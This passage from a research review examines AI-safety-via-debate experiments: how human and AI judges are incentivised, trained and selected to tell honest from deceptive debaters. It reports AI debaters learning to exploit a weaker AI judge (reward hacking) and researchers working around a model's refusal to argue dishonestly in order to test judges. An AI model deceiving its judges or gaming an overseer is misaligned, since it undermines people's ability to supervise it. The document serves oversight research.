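With arguments, the share of wrong answers fell by about seven points and the share of correct answers by about twelve. If the questions were equally hard in both periods, judges would have been right on about 63% of the extra questions they skipped. That is between the original break-even point of 57% and the later one of 71%, so these judges seem to have responded sensibly to the new amounts. Without arguments, the same calculation gives 77%, which suggests that judges were skipping questions they should have answered.

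Accuracy on answered questions rose from 78% to 82% with arguments, but Parrish and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the bonus rule once they excluded abstentions. The rule did significantly affect where judges placed the slider (p < 0.01).

Even a significant rise would have been hard to interpret. All judges worked under the original rule first, so they had more practice by the time it changed. They had also been seeing their bonus after each question, which told them how well they were doing. A fair test would have required assigning the two rules at random or having half of the judges start with the stricter one.

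Accuracy on answered questions can also rise without any improvement in judgment, because judges skip the questions they find hardest. Carro and colleagues found a similar effect when they discarded the less confident decisions that people had made after reading AI debates. Accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0% when they kept only the 27.6% of decisions with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100. This kind of selection is useful if someone else can deal with the remaining questions.

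### Incentives and accuracy

The new bonuses and instructions together made judges more willing to abstain and less willing to claim high confidence. There is no comparable evidence for the logarithmic score, because every judge in 2023 worked under it. Neither experiment showed that an incentive made judges better at telling which of two answers was correct.

This is not surprising, since a scoring rule gives the judge no new information about the story. It could raise accuracy indirectly by making judges read more closely or ask for another quote. In 2023, however, asking for another quote usually meant taking a penalty for another round. The penalty may have reduced the number of correct answers, and comparing judges with and without it would show by how much.

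## Correctness feedback, practice and the selection of judges

A scoring rule may make judges try harder, but it doesn't teach them to recognise a misleading argument. Experimenters have also told judges after each decision whether they were right (correctness feedback), given them many debates to practise on, and kept only the people who judged well. Each of these can raise a group's average accuracy, but their effects are hard to separate. A judge who has had feedback on fifty questions has also practised on them. If weak judges leave during the experiment, the average rises even if nobody has learned anything. For example, if half of a group is right 60% of the time and the other half 80%, dropping the weaker half raises the average from 70% to 80%.

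### The four-point rise in the single-turn experiment

In the single-turn experiment of 2022, judges learned whether they were right as soon as they submitted an answer. Parrish and colleagues hoped this would help judges improve and keep them interested. A correct answer earned $0.40 on top of a base payment of $0.15, so judges could also tell from the feedback how much they had earned.

Judges' accuracy rose by about four percentage points between their first ten tasks and their last ten. The rise was similar whether they had only the passage, the passage with snippets, or the passage with snippets and arguments. Weak judges dropping out can't explain much of the rise, because the analysis covers judges who completed at least 50 tasks in a condition and so largely compares the same people early and late.

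Chance might explain the rise in any one condition. The published data contain about 4,400 decisions per condition, enough for at most 88 judges with 50 tasks each. With that many judges, chance could produce a difference of about four points between their first ten and last ten answers. Chance is a less likely explanation for a similar rise in all three conditions, although Parrish and colleagues report no significance test.

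Even if the rise is real, feedback may not have caused it. Every judge received feedback, so there was no comparison group that did the same tasks without learning the answers. Parrish and colleagues suggest that judges may have got used to the format or worked out a moderately effective strategy. They also found that most of the gain came after the first 20 tasks. Getting used to a timer and a few buttons shouldn't take that long, so judges were probably learning a strategy. But they could have learned it without feedback, by searching many stories and noticing which searches worked.

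Judges also improved when they had only the passage and no arguments to assess, so they must have learned something other than how to assess arguments, such as which words to look for. If feedback had taught judges to recognize misleading arguments, accuracy should have risen more in the condition with arguments, and it didn't. The experiment could have missed an extra gain of a point or two. Still, judges seem mainly to have become better at searching a text, which wouldn't help a judge who can't see it.

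In the pilot of the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues told judges how they had done a few days after they finished all their tasks. In the main experiment, judges saw their bonus after each question. Comparing the two isn't a fair test of faster feedback, because the pilot judges first had to answer without the passage, and the weaker half of them did not continue to the main experiment.

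### Feedback and practice in 2023

After each debate in the 2023 study, the software showed the judge and debaters the correct answer, and each of them filled in a questionnaire. Judges explained why they had been right or wrong and rated the soundness of their own reasoning from 1 to 5. The debaters also rated the judge's reasoning. Three leaderboards ranked participants by their average scores as judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters. The group also met to review debates that had gone wrong.

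Correctness feedback rewards a lucky guess as much as a good inference, so a judge who trusted the more confident debater and happened to be right may do the same next time. The ratings of reasoning address this weakness, but participants already knew the answer when they gave them, and reasoning tends to look better when it has led to the right answer.

Michael and colleagues gave judges feedback because they wanted to measure debate between people who play as well as people can, which they describe as getting close to an equilibrium between human players. A trick that deceives only beginners would make debate look worse than it is, so judges had to learn quickly in the limited time for collecting data. The researchers add that feedback may not be available once people use debate to supervise AI, since nobody may know the correct answer.

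Judges had few mistakes of their own to learn from. If all 19 participants judged equally often, each decided about eight human debates and got one or two wrong. Group reviews probably contributed little to the 84% accuracy in human debates, though they could have let everyone learn from each mistake. Participants were already experienced at judging human debates when regular reviews began, and they used the reviews mostly to discuss consultancies and GPT-4. The advice on questioning consultants came from these discussions.

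Practice could have taught judges what to ask for and how dishonest debaters behave, partly through playing the dishonest debater themselves. They couldn't reuse what they knew of a plot, because each participant judged only one question about each story. They could also have learned the habits of particular colleagues. The software hid participants' identities until they had filled in the questionnaire, but the questionnaire included a question about who they thought had taken part. It is unknown whether judges recognised colleagues' writing styles and knew how those colleagues usually argued for a wrong answer. If they did, practice would have raised accuracy in this group without making the judges any better with strangers.

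Michael and colleagues do not report how judges' accuracy varied with the number of debates they had completed. Other researchers could try to estimate this from the experiment's data, which Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) released in *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"*, but the estimate would be imprecise. If they split the 154 human debates into an earlier and a later half, accuracy would have to differ by about 12 percentage points between the halves to be distinguishable from chance.

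The curve would also be hard to interpret because the debaters were practising at the same time, and better debaters can raise a judge's measured accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an AI judge was four points more accurate with AI debaters trained to win debates than with debaters at an earlier stage of training, even though the researchers never trained the judge on these debaters' transcripts. A rising curve in the NYU data could therefore come from honest debaters who had learned to choose better quotes, and the curve could stay flat while judges improved if dishonest debaters were improving as well.

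### Choosing judges in advance

Experimenters have mostly selected judges before the main experiment. For the single-turn experiment, 400 crowdworkers took a test with ten questions about short passages. 249 of them scored above the 90% threshold, and 194 went on to judge. About one in ten judging tasks was a disguised attention check. In some of these checks, the wrong answer came with a snippet or argument that belonged to another question. The experimenters excluded the 6.2% of judges who scored below 60% after at least five checks. Tests like these remove people who read badly or don't try, but they don't identify those who can tell a sound argument from a clever false one.

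The two-turn experiment came closer to testing this skill. Parrish and colleagues received 144 applications, each with a few sentences on whether logic or evidence is more helpful in assessing an argument, and a short persuasive story about the applicant's favourite fruit. The researchers rated 56 applicants as strong candidates and hired 32, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors. These 32 judged the pilot debates, and the researchers kept the 16 who did best after seeing the passage.

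The researchers chose judges using one set of questions and measured their accuracy on another, which is a sound way to select them. But the 16 people who weren't selected didn't take part in the main experiment, so we can't tell how much selection raised accuracy. The selected judges were no more accurate with arguments than without them, so choosing better judges was not enough to make this form of debate useful.

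The single-turn data give some idea of how well a judge's past accuracy predicts later accuracy. Parrish and colleagues compared the scores of judges who had completed at least ten tasks in each condition. The correlation was 0.43 between the passage-only condition and the condition with snippets and arguments, 0.30 between the passage-only and snippet conditions, and 0.15 between the two conditions with snippets. If scores are equally spread out in two conditions, a judge who scores ten points above average in one would be expected to score about four points above average in the other when the correlation is 0.43, but only one or two points above when it is 0.15.

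These correlations probably understate how consistent judges are. Some judges completed only ten tasks in a condition, and someone who is right 70% of the time will often score 60% or 80% on ten questions. An experimenter who selects judges with a short test will partly be selecting for luck, so a longer test would identify good judges more reliably.

All of these methods require questions with known answers. Khan and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement when they chose human judges for debates between AI systems. They trained 30 people, then kept 21 based on how much they agreed with the other judges and how well they explained their decisions. Selecting judges this way would also work for questions that nobody can answer with certainty. But judges who make the same mistake will agree with each other, so a judge who sees through a popular false argument may look unreliable. The judges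 in these debates were 88% accurate, but they had been both trained and selected, so the result doesn't show how much either step contributed.

There may also be a limit to what good judges can do. OpenAI's clever, motivated judges failed to judge free-text debates reliably after about an hour. Later, Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of honest arguments about physics as trees of smaller claims. The two sides differed very little in their confidence about the claims at the ends of the branches, with at most one side nearly certain and the other 96% sure. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to rule for the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable. More practice might make a judge more careful, but few people can reliably tell 96% from 99% in a subject they don't know.

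### Judges with perfect records

In the 2023 experiment, the two best judges judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them. Everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. This doesn't establish that a project using only these judges would get more than 90% accuracy.

But these groups were chosen after their results were known, and luck affects such results. If all judges were equally good, with an 84% chance of being right in each debate, and each decided ten debates, about half of them would score 90% or more. We would therefore expect a top half with scores like these even if there were no differences in skill.

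The 36 correct decisions are more impressive, but these two judges may still make mistakes. Two judges with a true accuracy of 92% would get 36 debates in a row right about 5% of the time, and the researchers chose this pair because of its record. Michael and colleagues also estimated that doubtful questions limit accuracy to about 92.5%, though they say the real limit may be higher because people can sometimes guess the intended answer to a bad question. If the estimate is roughly right, a perfect record must involve some luck.

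Michael and colleagues checked their main result with a statistical model that estimates differences in skill better because it allows for luck. The table shows accuracies calculated from their published figures. Its weaker and stronger judges are one standard deviation below and above the typical judge, so about two thirds of judges should fall between them.

| Condition | Weaker judge | Typical judge | Stronger judge |
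|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| Human consultancy | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-4 debate | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 52% | 86% | 97% |

On these estimates, replacing a typical judge with a stronger one would add only four or five points in human debates, but about 11 points in consultancy. Michael and colleagues noted that judges varied especially widely with GPT-4 consultants. Only some judges may have discovered how to get GPT-4 to reveal that it was arguing for a wrong answer.

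However, the model's estimate of how much judges differ in GPT-4 consultancy is based on only 76 consultancies, so the 52% and 97% could be far off. The general pattern is still plausible, because a good opponent points out some of the errors that a weak judge would otherwise have to find alone.

### Mistakes that training would have to correct

Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy that a judge had decided wrongly and labelled the causes. The errors they attributed to judges are shown below, apart from premature endings and the failure to get key evidence out of dishonest consultants. The counts are calculated from their percentages, and one decision can have several causes.

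| What the judge did | Wrong debates (of 24) | Wrong consultancies (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 9 | 5 |
| Followed a false intuition that the dishonest debater encouraged | 7 | 6 |
| Misread or misinterpreted the question | 4 | 1 |
| Decided on the basis of superficial behaviour | 3 | 2 |
| Was persuaded by rhetoric and style | 2 | 2 |

The judges' most common error in debates was missing a clear argument. Judges might avoid it by listing each side's main points before deciding, or by rereading the debate. Another round can also help, as it did in the debate about "The Cool War". If training had prevented all nine of these errors and the judges had then decided correctly, accuracy would have risen from 84% to 90%. This estimate is optimistic because some of these debates had other problems too. In 11 of the 24 wrongly decided debates, for instance,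 the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which training judges would not fix.

A false intuition is harder to correct because the judge doesn't experience it as a mistake. Most judges in the 2023 study had no opinion at the start, so a dishonest debater had to encourage a false intuition during the debate. Judges may do worse on subjects where they already hold strong views. Michael and colleagues did not test this, but they recommend training judges on hard questions that exploit common biases.

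Experiments with AI debaters suggest that a judge's existing beliefs matter. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debate about COVID-19 claims helped judges most when they already accepted the scientific consensus. Carro and colleagues found that people who were less confident at the start benefited more from debate. Choosing judges for their beliefs would only work if the experimenters already knew which beliefs were true. Choosing people who say they are unsure seems more practical, though none of these experiments tested selecting judges this way.

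Experimenters can also combine judges' votes instead of looking for the best judge. Carro and colleagues tried several ways of doing this, and the most accurate was a weighted vote, which counts some judges' votes more than others. Its accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Individual judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but it started lower, so these figures alone don't show that voting improved on a single judge.

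The researchers knew the correct answers when they labelled judges' errors. This makes the labels less reliable, because an argument is much easier to call clear once you know it is right.

### What a proper test would need

Michael and colleagues recommend that future projects give skilled judges continuous feedback and calibration training. Neither they nor the earlier teams compared trained judges with untrained ones. A short search of work from 2024 to 2026 found no controlled test of feedback or judge training in debate. Khan and colleagues trained all their judges, while Carro and colleagues had each person judge a single debate, so judges had no chance to practice.

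In this later work, the intervention closest to judge training is in *Confirmation bias* (2025), which required people to consider an AI system's arguments for both answers before they talked to it freely. The study concludes that giving judges meaningful help is not easy when an AI system is usually but not always right. Its researchers also hoped to learn how the most successful judges work so that developers could train AI models to imitate those judges, which would require separating skilled judges from lucky ones.

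A test of feedback would have to be much larger than the 2023 experiment. Suppose that judges are right 78% of the time without feedback and 84% with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgments needed in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.78 × 0.22 + 0.84 × 0.16) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 670.

That makes about 1,340 judgments, compared with 154 human debates in 2023. Counting consultancies and sessions with GPT-4, the NYU group collected 413 judgments in about seven months. At that rate, 1,340 would take almost two years.

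The formula also assumes the judgments are independent. Each judge can be in only one feedback group, because a judge can't unlearn what the feedback taught, so a few unusually good judges in one group could distort the result. If each judge decided 20 debates, 670 judgments would require 34 judges per group. The number would be closer to 50 if judges differed in skill as much as Michael and colleagues estimated for human debate.

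The same experiment could separate the effects of feedback, practice and selection. All judges would first decide some debates without learning the answers. The researchers would then randomly assign them to practise with feedback, without feedback, or not at all, and finally test everyone on new stories. Comparing the two groups that practised would show the effect of feedback, and comparing practice without feedback to no practice would show the effect of familiarity. To measure selection, the researchers could take the half of the judges who did best on the first debates and see how much better they did than the rest on the final ones. Using three groups instead of two would raise the total to about 150 judges.

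Researchers could run this experiment without writing hundreds of new debates by showing the finished 2023 debates to new judges, who would each read a different selection. These judges couldn't ask questions or decide when to end the debate, so the experiment would only show whether training makes people better at reading a debate, not whether they had learned to ask for the right quote.

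## What the human pilots prepared for

The NYU researchers ran human debates partly to prepare for training AI systems with debate. People could use these pilots to practise before judging AI debates, AI judges could learn from people's decisions, and researchers could find out which rules work. The pilots clearly helped researchers improve the rules, but it is much less clear that they prepared human or AI judges for stronger debaters.

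### The 2023 training plan

Michael and colleagues set out a plan for making debate part of how developers train AI systems:

1. Collect hard questions on many subjects, each with a known correct answer and a plausible wrong one.
2. Hire skilled judges who aren't experts in those subjects, and give them calibration training and continuous feedback. They judge debates between AI systems, human experts or both.
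3. Train an AI judge on their decisions.
4. Train AI debaters by having them debate copies of themselves, with the AI judge deciding who wins.

Developers would need an AI judge because people can't make enough decisions. The NYU group took about seven months to collect 413 decisions, while Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 from AI judges for a single paper. Under the 2023 plan, people would keep checking the AI judge on new subjects and as the debaters improved. Otherwise the debaters might learn to win by exploiting the judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking.

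Michael and colleagues left open whether the AI judge should learn to predict the correct answer or the probabilities human judges gave. An AI judge trained to predict correct answers might ignore the debate and answer from memory, because the QuALITY stories are in the public domain and a language model may have read them in training. Debaters would then get no useful signal about their arguments. Predicting human judgments might avoid this, though the researchers weren't sure it would do so completely.

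An AI judge that imitates people would also learn their mistakes. The NYU judges were overconfident when they felt most sure, so an AI judge trained on their probabilities would probably be overconfident too. It would then reward debaters for whatever had made the human judges too sure.

Irving and Askell argued for studying human judges first because they assumed that the judge would still be human once AI systems could debate. The 2023 plan weakens this argument, because an AI judge would make most of the decisions. But it also gives researchers another reason to study people first, because if one AI judge learns from a group of people, a bias they share could affect every debate it decides.

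The plan also requires a steady supply of questions that judges can't already answer. Judges learn about a subject as they judge debates on it, so they gradually stop being non-experts. With fiction, researchers can switch to a new story. Michael and colleagues expected this to be harder in other fields.

### How researchers reused the debates

Khan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo as a debater on 1,063 arguments from winning debaters in the NYU debates. They trained it to write each argument given the debate so far. The stories were too long for the model, so they kept only the text around the quotes, which shortened the average story from about 7,000 tokens to 2,800.

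Training made the model more persuasive than the original GPT-3.5-Turbo but less persuasive than Anthropic's Claude 2.0. Khan and colleagues had hoped for a larger improvement and attributed the shortfall to the limit on text length. They also tried showing Claude 2.1 example transcripts with the winner and loser marked. Eight examples made little difference, and 32 made it a worse debater. Having the model write eight arguments and picking the most persuasive one worked much better.

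The same team had GPT-4 judge the NYU transcripts, but left this test out of its paper. One member later reported, without giving figures, that GPT-4 was more accurate on debates than on consultancies and agreed with the human judges much more often on debates. Some of that agreement follows from accuracy alone, because two judges who are usually right will usually agree. For example, if their mistakes are unrelated, two judges who are right 84% and 80% of the time will agree in about 70% of debates, while two who are right 74% and 60% of the time will agree in only about 55%.

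Later comparisons don't show a consistent difference between human and AI judges. In the main experiment by Khan and colleagues, people were right in 88% of debates and GPT-4-Turbo in 76%. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. AI judges were right 69.8% of the time by default and 78.5% when the researchers gave them the background and beliefs of particular people.

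Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. Both models answered most questions correctly before the debate, whereas people started at 41.3%, so the models are poor substitutes for a judge who has to rely on the debaters.

These AI judges were general-purpose models following written instructions, so their results don't directly show how an AI judge trained on human decisions would perform. Carro and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, who trained AI debaters against a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge, a problem Michael and colleagues wanted human judges to keep watching for.

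### Preparing people to judge AI debates

Khan and colleagues spent far longer preparing human judges than earlier teams had. In late 2023, they hired 30 people at $35 an hour. In the first week, each person answered 24 questions about magazine articles from the easier part of QuALITY and saw the correct answer after each one. In the second week, they answered 24 questions about science fiction stories from the hard subset, without seeing the correct answers afterward.

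The researchers then dropped everyone who was in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges or who wrote poor explanations, which left 21 judges. When they later checked the official answers, they found that agreement had been a good substitute for accuracy, because ranking people by either one gave nearly the same order.

The calibration training went badly at first because many judges misunderstood the score on their screens. Like NYU's scoring rule, it rewarded honest probabilities, but these judges concluded that they should always claim to be as sure as possible. The researchers removed the score, told judges to aim for good calibration, and had them play an online calibration game for an hour or two.

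The researchers then ran seven preliminary experiments over five weeks and collected 2,362 judgments. They tried different AI models, instructions and argument lengths. In the sixth experiment, they adopted NYU's practice of letting a consultant write twice as much as each debater, to make sure debate wasn't winning only because its transcripts were longer.

In every experiment that included debates judges could only read, they were right in 86% to 92% of those debates. The questions changed each time, so small differences mean little, but five weeks of revisions probably added a few percentage points at most. The revisions did make the comparison with consultancy fairer.

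In the main experiment, the 21 judges made 953 judgments on 47 new questions. They were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, and did no better in debates where they could question the debaters. They were no longer told whether they had been right, so they lacked the continuous feedback recommended in the NYU plan. In a later test with 24 other questions, they were right 60% of the time without a transcript.

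Combining judges' votes raised accuracy further. When the researchers gave more weight to confident votes, six judges together were right 95% to 98% of the time. Each judge had read a different debate on the same question, so combining votes could make up for a badly argued debate as well as a careless judge.

### Whether the pilots predicted judges' mistakes

Both teams labelled the causes of judges' wrong decisions. If human debates are good preparation for AI debates, judges should make mistakes for the same reasons in both.

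| Cause of a wrong decision | Michael and colleagues (human experts) | Khan and colleagues (AI experts) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used the evidence poorly | 46% of wrong debates | 67% of wrong debates |
| Honest debater did not properly answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Judge followed a false intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Debate was hard to follow | 4% | 9% |
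| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% of wrong consultancies | 74% of wrong consultancies |

The teams defined some of these categories differently, so the exact percentages aren't comparable. But the human pilots did predict the most common problem in each condition.

False intuitions caused far fewer mistakes with AI debaters than with human ones. Training may have made the judges more careful, or the AI debaters may have been worse than NYU's students at exploiting what judges found plausible. If the second explanation is right, the human pilots gave judges harder practice than the AI systems of 2023 could have, though this might not be true of later systems.

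### Judging programs without knowing how to program

In 2024, NYU researchers tried to put judges at a much greater disadvantage than not having read a story. They asked people who had never programmed to judge debates about computer code. Each judge saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the program would produce. The judges could search the web.

The researchers ran two small pilots with five judges who had taken part in the experiments by Khan and colleagues. Each pilot had 10 debates and 10 consultancies about the same four questions. The first used GPT-4-Turbo and fairly easy programming problems. The second used Claude 3 Opus and harder problems of the kind found in job interviews.

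The project failed because the AI systems were not good enough at defending wrong answers. On easy problems, they argued for wrong answers so badly that they seldom deceived the judges, even in consultancy. On hard problems, the systems defending the correct answer also made too many mistakes. Claude 3 Opus refused to help when its instructions hinted at lying, so the researchers removed those hints. They also had another copy of the model write a false step-by-step record of what the program did for the dishonest side to use, but that side still made obvious errors.

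The high accuracy meant the experiment wasn't testing what the researchers were interested in, which was AI systems that can deceive people who know less. They had no such system for these questions, so they dropped the project in this form. They did not count the result as evidence against debate.

Khan and colleagues had run into a similar problem on several sets of exam questions. AI systems trained to be honest sometimes concede when told to defend a wrong answer, so a judge can be right every time without learning to resist a good lie. To avoid rewarding concessions, the team improved its debaters by measuring how often they persuaded the judge rather than how often the judge was right.

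The code pilots therefore can't show whether practice on stories helps people judge debates about programming, but they exposed the problem after only 40 sessions. The judges' habits might also have been a concern in the longer run, because they visited fewer than one website per session on average despite knowing nothing about the subject.

### Claims that judges already had opinions about

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested judges who already had opinions about the topic, whereas NYU's judges usually had none about a story they hadn't read. Of the 68 judges, 34 accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 were sceptical of it. They assessed specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, used scientific sources to argue for one or both sides over three rounds, and judges could ask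 questions.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Final advantage of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the consensus | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its advantage over consultancy was larger for judges who accepted the consensus because consultancy made them less accurate. When these judges started with the correct answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% were still right at the end. Debate's 4.7-point advantage among sceptical judges could easily be due to chance. The researchers also tested debate on claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

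The result is encouraging because debate helped people whose general views made some false claims seem plausible. The result doesn't show that practice prepares judges for such topics, since the researchers didn't compare people who had practised on other debates with people who hadn't.

In 2026, Carro and colleagues tested beliefs about lesser-known subjects. By design, about half of their participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than those in the earlier experiments, and had no hidden passage to quote from. The published percentages fit 38 correct answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after it. The improvement is statistically significant, but 53 out of 92 is not reliably better than guessing.

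In another condition, participants read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. For example, someone might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a clear gain would have shown only that participants had learned something about the topic, not that they had become better judges.

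### Whether practice carries over to other subjects

Khan and colleagues' judges learned the correct answers only for easy questions about magazine articles, then did well on hard questions about fiction. This is the best evidence that judging skill transfers. The researchers chose this design because people will eventually have to judge questions that nobody can check. But the study had no untrained group, and people with no practice might have done nearly as well.

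What the judges practised may also matter. Of the 16 who filled in a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes. Relying on quotes makes sense when software has checked them, but it would help little in debates like those of Carro and colleagues, where debaters had no hidden text to quote. A judge of a debate about code needs another way to check claims, such as running the program.

Researchers could test whether training transfers between subjects by training one group of judges on debates about stories, leaving another untrained, and having both judge the same debates about science or code. If the trained group did better, the benefit would have to come from something more general than familiarity with fiction. None of the experiments with human judges described here made this comparison.

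### When the AI is more persuasive than a debate champion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against much stronger opponents than NYU's student debaters. They recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

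Members of the public rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a debater or an AI system, and rated it again. Those who talked to a debater moved 8.3 points towards the debater's side, compared with people who chatted about something unrelated. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their average effect rose by one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

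When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the coached debaters, it lost its advantage and was only as persuasive as they were. Its normal replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost immediately, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Under the limits, the AI's factual claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

People were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

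These findings suggest that judges who practised on student debaters have not encountered anything as persuasive as current AI systems. But they don't show how often such judges would pick the wrong answer, because the participants weren't trying to find a correct one. The setting was also closer to consultancy than to debate, since nobody argued against the AI, and no software checked its quotes.

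In experiments by Khan and colleagues, an AI judge became less accurate as AI consultants were made more persuasive, but more accurate as AI debaters were, because debaters gained more when defending the correct answer than when defending the wrong one. Human judges were also more accurate with debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo than with debates between two weaker models. A more persuasive liar may therefore be less dangerous if the honest side is equally persuasive.

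This trend may not continue. The debaters were models that developers had trained to be helpful and honest, and they were arguing about stories they could quote. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their debaters might have missed a successful dishonest strategy. Practising against weak liars might also make judges overconfident.

Pilots can easily test word limits as a precaution by giving judges the same debates with shorter and longer arguments and checking whether accuracy changes. NYU allowed each debater 750 characters per turn, roughly 130 words, while Khan and colleagues allowed 150 words. Both limits are well below the average length of the AI's replies in the persuasion experiments, but above the length at which the AI only matched the coached debaters.

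Pilots with human debaters are less useful for discovering what a stronger debater might do. They are also slow. Michael and colleagues needed nearly a year to get from their first pilots to their final results, while Khan and colleagues could revise their AI debaters and test them on people again within days. But as the code project showed, revising debaters quickly doesn't help if all of them are bad at lying. Its researchers suggested using models that developers had trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse dishonest requests. AI companies may have such models, which researchers could use to test whether judges who have practised on human debates can resist a capable liar.
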